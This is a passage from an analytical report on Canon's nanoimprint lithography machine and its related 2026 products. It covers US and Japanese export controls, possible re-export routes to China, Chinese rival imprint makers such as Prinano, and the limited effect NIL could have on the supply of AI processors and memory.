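In 2026 Canon announced three other products for chip factories. The first, which comes directly from NIL, is "inkjet-based adaptive planarization", presented in January (Canon, 2026). It is a commercial version of the flattening treatment that Canon's engineers had tested on uneven wafers. Inkjet nozzles deposit more liquid over the low parts of a wafer and less over the high parts before a flat plate presses down. Canon says this reduces unevenness to 5 nm or less and plans to sell the equipment in 2027. Factories now flatten wafers by spinning on liquid films or by polishing, which takes several steps.

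This machine uses much of what Canon learned from NIL while avoiding NIL's worst problems. The plate has no fine pattern that could break or wear away, and there are no circuit lines to align with the layer below. Customers could also use it on wafers they print with EUV, so its sales don't have to depend on whether NIL succeeds.

The other two products are optical scanners, both due in December 2026. The KrF model is Canon's first new KrF scanner in 14 years, and prints 400 wafers an hour with an overlay of 4.0 nm. It is as fast as ASML's top KrF machine, according to *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. The ArF dry model prints details down to 65 nm, and Canon offers it for memory, power chips and sensors.

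These launches could be a hedge against the failure of NIL. Canon has waited years for production orders for its NIL machines, while AI has raised demand for memory and therefore for older kinds of lithography machine. Stacked flash needs more KrF exposures as the stacks grow taller, and investment by companies including Kioxia and Micron supports that market. The move to stacked flash, which weakened the case for NIL, has therefore helped Canon's optical business.

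The scanners are better explained as a widening of Canon's product range than as a hedge against NIL failing. They do not compete with NIL, because their patterns are several times coarser and a chip needs both coarse and fine layers. A memory maker could buy all three kinds of machine. Canon also shipped more NIL machines in the same year, which it would have had little reason to do if it were abandoning the technology. The planarization machine looks more like a hedge, because it could earn a return on the NIL research even if no chipmaker ever uses NIL to print circuits.

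## Could it weaken export controls or add to the supply of AI chips?

Canon's machine is unlikely to weaken export controls much or add much to the supply of AI chips in the next few years. The US and Japan both restrict its export, and although their rules leave gaps, no machine is known to have reached China through them. A Chinese factory that obtained one would need a steady supply of masks and would face the same defects and alignment errors as Canon's existing customers. NIL could help the supply of AI chips sooner if it is used to make memory than if it is used to make processors.

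### Why lithography is a control point

Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers have to print their finest layers with DUV machines, the best of which print lines about 38 nm wide. Doubling the number of lines through extra deposition and etching reduces the width to 19 nm, and a second doubling reduces it to 9.5 nm. To match the 13 nm lines that EUV prints in one exposure, a factory has to double the lines twice and then use further exposures to cut them into separate wires. Every extra step costs money, takes machine time, and can introduce a fault or misalignment.

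The EUV ban has therefore made advanced chips more expensive in China without stopping their production. Chinese factories relied on Western DUV machines that they could still buy. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous blogger @lithos_graphein (2026), estimates that 350 advanced ASML machines are operating there. The MATCH Act, attached to the US Senate's defence bill in November 2026, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version would also cut off their servicing.

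A stamp that printed 14 nm lines in one step would remove much of the disadvantage that the EUV ban imposes on Chinese factories. It would be even more useful to them if they could no longer get DUV machines and spare parts.

### The question of sales to China

When Canon launched the machine in 2023, the technology analyst Richard Windsor argued that the EUV ban might have given Canon a reason to commercialise a process it could export to China, Mobile World Live reported. But he expected the US to close loopholes, which would leave China to concentrate on older 28 to 45 nm chips. He underestimated what Chinese factories could do with DUV.

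Mitarai, Canon's chief executive, played down the idea within weeks of the launch. "My understanding is that exports of anything beyond 14nm technology is banned," he said, adding that he did not think Canon could sell to China. The remark appears in a forum thread on Tom's Hardware's *Canon's Nanoimprint Litho Tool Could Disrupt Wafer Fab Equipment Market*. Mitarai was probably referring to the 14 nm node, since US rules class logic chips at the "16/14 nm" node or below as advanced. The machine's 14 nm linewidth is a different measure.

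Takeishi, the head of Canon's industrial group, was less definite when asked how far Canon had considered the risk of sanctions while developing the machine: "It's come to a point where nobody knows where the risks are" (Yole Group). In January 2024, Fortune still called sales to Chinese customers a "big question".

### What US law covers

The US control list has three entries for imprint machines. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in December 2024, added the two that depend on overlay.

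| Entry | Imprint machines covered | Exports that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | Able to make features of 45 nm or less | To China and many other countries |
| 3B001.f.5 | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | To China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| 3B993.f.2 | Overlay from 1.5 to 4.0 nm | To specific listed companies |

Canon's machine fits both 3B001.f.2 and 3B993.f.2. The 4.0 nm overlay limit matches the figure on Canon's product page, so the drafters may well have had this machine in mind. The corresponding limit for DUV scanners is 2.40 nm. The Bureau put the less accurate machines in 3B993 because it believes they also have legitimate uses in making older chips. If Canon reduced the overlay to below 1.5 nm, as the most demanding processor layers probably require, the machine would come under the stricter 3B001.f.5.

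These entries apply directly to exports from the US, but Canon is a Japanese manufacturer. The US controls foreign-made equipment through its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with certain US technology and some goods that merely contain a chip made with US tools. The Bureau presumes that practically every chip was made with such tools. Canon's machine might be covered even if it contained no chips, since much of its technology came from the Texas company that Canon bought.

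The December 2024 text contains two such rules for chipmaking equipment. One applies to shipments to China in general, but it covers only one of the three imprint entries, 3B001.f.5, so it does not cover Canon's present machine. The other covers 3B001.f.2 and 3B993, but only if a "Footnote 5" company takes part in the deal. The US gives companies this mark on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting or potentially supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

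Both rules largely exempt exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the UK. The Bureau's reason is that these governments take part in international export-control agreements and can restrict the equipment themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not among the 33. It is therefore mainly up to the Japanese government whether Canon can ship a machine directly from Japan to China.

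### What Japanese law covers

For some time, it was unclear to outsiders whether Japan restricted exports of Canon's machine. OODA Loop noted in 2023 that the chipmaking export controls Japan expanded that July did not explicitly name nanoimprint. Koch and Patel wrote in 2025 that Japan "doesn't publish exact numbers" but probably restricts the machine.

Japan's control list includes imprint lithography machines that can achieve linewidths of 45 nm or less, according to *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide from CISTEC, the Japanese industry body for export controls. The US entry 3B001.f.2 uses the same threshold, and Canon's machine easily meets it. The Japanese entry excludes imprint machines covered by another paragraph, so Japan, like the US, seems to treat some of them separately.

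Exporters need a licence for equipment on the list, and the government can grant or refuse it. Japan's 2023 equipment controls resembled the US and Dutch ones but did not name China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*. The text of the controls alone therefore doesn't determine whether Canon could sell to a particular Chinese buyer.

Japan has tightened its controls several times since. In September 2024 the trade ministry revised the thresholds for some of the 23 types of chipmaking equipment it had added in 2023, partly to keep them in line with other countries' rules (METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024)). In 2025, Japan announced new restrictions that reportedly included lithography machines, and added 42 Chinese companies to its blacklist (Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*).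 Hamamoto, writing for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, lists further changes in October 2025 and February 2026, and had found no newer amendments by 6 November 2026.

The two countries' lists also overlap on equipment that an imprint factory would need. CISTEC (2026) prints a US entry for wafer-inspection machines beside a Japanese one, though only for reference. The US entry covers machines that can detect defects of 21 nm or smaller. This equipment is especially important for NIL because a factory that can't check every imprint mask has to look for repeating defects on the printed wafers.

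### Could a machine reach China through a third country?

Koch and Patel argue that Japan's controls contain "a serious gap" because they do not prohibit re-export. A buyer outside China could send a Canon machine on to a leading Chinese chipmaker. In theory, they write, this would bring EUV-level technology into China. They want the US to end its exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

US law partly closes this gap. The table shows when the December 2024 text requires a US licence for a 3B993 machine going to a Footnote 5 factory in China, assuming the machine meets the test for US technology or chips.

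| Route | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A non-Chinese company ships from Japan or another exempt country | No |
| A company with a Chinese parent ships from any country | Yes |
| Any company ships from Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | Yes |
| A non-Chinese company ships from South Korea | Only if South Korea has no equivalent control |
| Another company passes the machine on within China | Yes |

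A middleman in Singapore would thus break US law by sending the machine to a listed factory without a licence, even if Japanese law allowed it. The two remaining legal routes are shipments from exempt countries, where the exporting country's own controls still apply, and sales to Chinese companies without a Footnote 5 designation, which would need a US licence to pass the machine on to a listed factory.

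There are also practical obstacles to diverting a machine. Canon has sold few of these machines, so an order from an unfamiliar buyer would stand out. The Bureau tells suppliers to treat it as a warning sign when a distributor with no factory orders equipment that the supplier normally installs for the user, or when someone asks for service on a machine whose licence history is uncertain. A diverted machine might therefore have to run without Canon's engineers and spare parts.

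Masks would be harder still to replace, because a machine in constant use would need hundreds of them a year even by Canon's estimate of mask life. A Chinese factory could not openly order them from DNP for a diverted machine. To make its own, it would need an electron-beam writer for the masters and a machine to copy them. Both the US and Japan control advanced mask writers. US law also restricts some imprint masks, but only those for chips in entry 3A001. That may exclude masks for many AI processors, which are in a separate entry, 3A090.

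These obstacles would not stop a buyer who wanted to study and copy the machine, since that takes only one machine and few masks. The re-export argument identifies a weakness in the law, but Koch and Patel offer no evidence that any machine has been diverted, and the two recipients that Canon has named are in Japan and Texas. Koch and Patel also doubt that the present machine could make advanced chips economically, although they think China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, or a Huawei company might try it because they have no better option. The legal weakness would become more serious if Canon fixed the machine's faults and sold it widely.

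### China's own imprint machines

A Chinese maker of nanoimprint machines would not need an export licence to sell to Chinese factories. The closest example is Prinano, based in Hangzhou. In 2025 it delivered what Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) describes as China's first semiconductor-grade step-and-repeat imprint system, which prints a wafer field by field, as Canon's does. On 5 June 2026 Litra, a photonic chip maker in Shenzhen, received a Prinano machine to replace an imported DUV machine on its production line.

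Prinano claims that its process produces photonic chips on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers without DUV and at 90% lower cost, according to *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026). The process has a paying customer, Litra, so it is more than a laboratory demonstration. But the delivery shows only that Litra intends to use the machine, and the cost figure comes from the seller. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports continuing debate over the technology's volumes, yields and usefulness for other kinds of chip.

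Photonic chips are much easier to make with nanoimprint than AI processors. They guide light through channels that are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, many times wider than the finest wires on a processor. According to Huxiu, suitable products usually have fewer than ten layers that need aligning, whereas advanced logic has dozens. These products also tolerate more leftover resist. A photonic chip can work with overlay errors that would ruin a processor, but rough edges still matter because they scatter light.

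Other Chinese companies have chosen similarly forgiving products. Tianren Weina in Qingdao makes about 30 imprint machines a year, and its customers produce biochips and the light-guiding plates in augmented-reality glasses. Huxiu expects NIL to do well in such niches but considers its use for advanced logic still exploratory. It also says nobody can yet predict how long a mask will last, which is a problem for Canon's machine too.

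Koch and Patel call Prinano "much less mature" than Canon, "for now". Sales to photonics companies could help Prinano improve by bringing in money and experience with masks and resist long before its machine is good enough for processors. A Chinese machine that matched Canon's would make the export controls on Canon largely pointless. It could also make US licences easier to obtain, because the Bureau's default for Footnote 5 companies is to consider applications case by case when a foreign machine that needs no US licence does the same job.

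### The effect on AI chip supply

China has a strong reason to want more chipmaking capacity, because more and better chips would help it more than additional power stations would. It has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

Whether NIL could supply AI chips depends first on defects. Suppose a factory used one four-station machine to imprint 20 layers of a large AI processor with an area of 8 square centimetres. If the machine imprinted one layer on 100 wafers an hour without pause, it could complete about 44,000 wafers a year. At 60 processors per wafer, that is 2.6 million processors a year before losses. With 0.03 defects per square centimetre in each layer, the highest density Canon measured in its tests, the simple yield model used earlier implies that fewer than 1%, or about 22,000, would work.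 At 0.0013 defects per square centimetre, about 2.1 million would work.

Real losses could be smaller, because makers can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a processor and sell the rest. They could also be larger, because the calculation ignores overlay errors, repeating defects and faults from every other production step. But the hundredfold difference is why smuggling in a few of today's machines would add little to China's supply of AI processors, while a machine that caused far fewer defects could add a great deal.

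Even if the machine produced fewer defects, a chipmaker would still have to be willing to use it. Foundries make most leading AI processors, and they would face high switching costs and need a large supply of reliable masks. No foundry has announced plans to print AI processors with NIL.

The number of machines also limits how much NIL could add to chip supply. Canon aims to sell 10 to 20 a year, which would add about as much printing capacity as five to nine EUV machines at the speeds Canon and ASML quote. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, so NIL would add only modestly to the world's capacity for fine patterns even if every Canon machine went into processor production.

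Extra processors are also of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips linked by vertical connections, and a packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor. Canon's machine does not make the vertical connections, stack the memory or assemble the package. The US restricts China's access to HBM and to some of the etching machines that cut the holes for the connections, so a Chinese chipmaker with working imprint machines would still be short of both.

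NIL is nevertheless most likely to affect AI through memory. The DRAM inside HBM tolerates more faults than a processor, and Micron has already studied NIL for DRAM. If imprinting made some DRAM layers cheaper, it could lower the cost of HBM or help manufacturers expand production. Memory makers that moved layers from EUV to NIL would also need fewer EUV machines, leaving more for processor factories. Neither effect can begin until memory makers adopt NIL for volume production, which Canon hopes will start in 2027.
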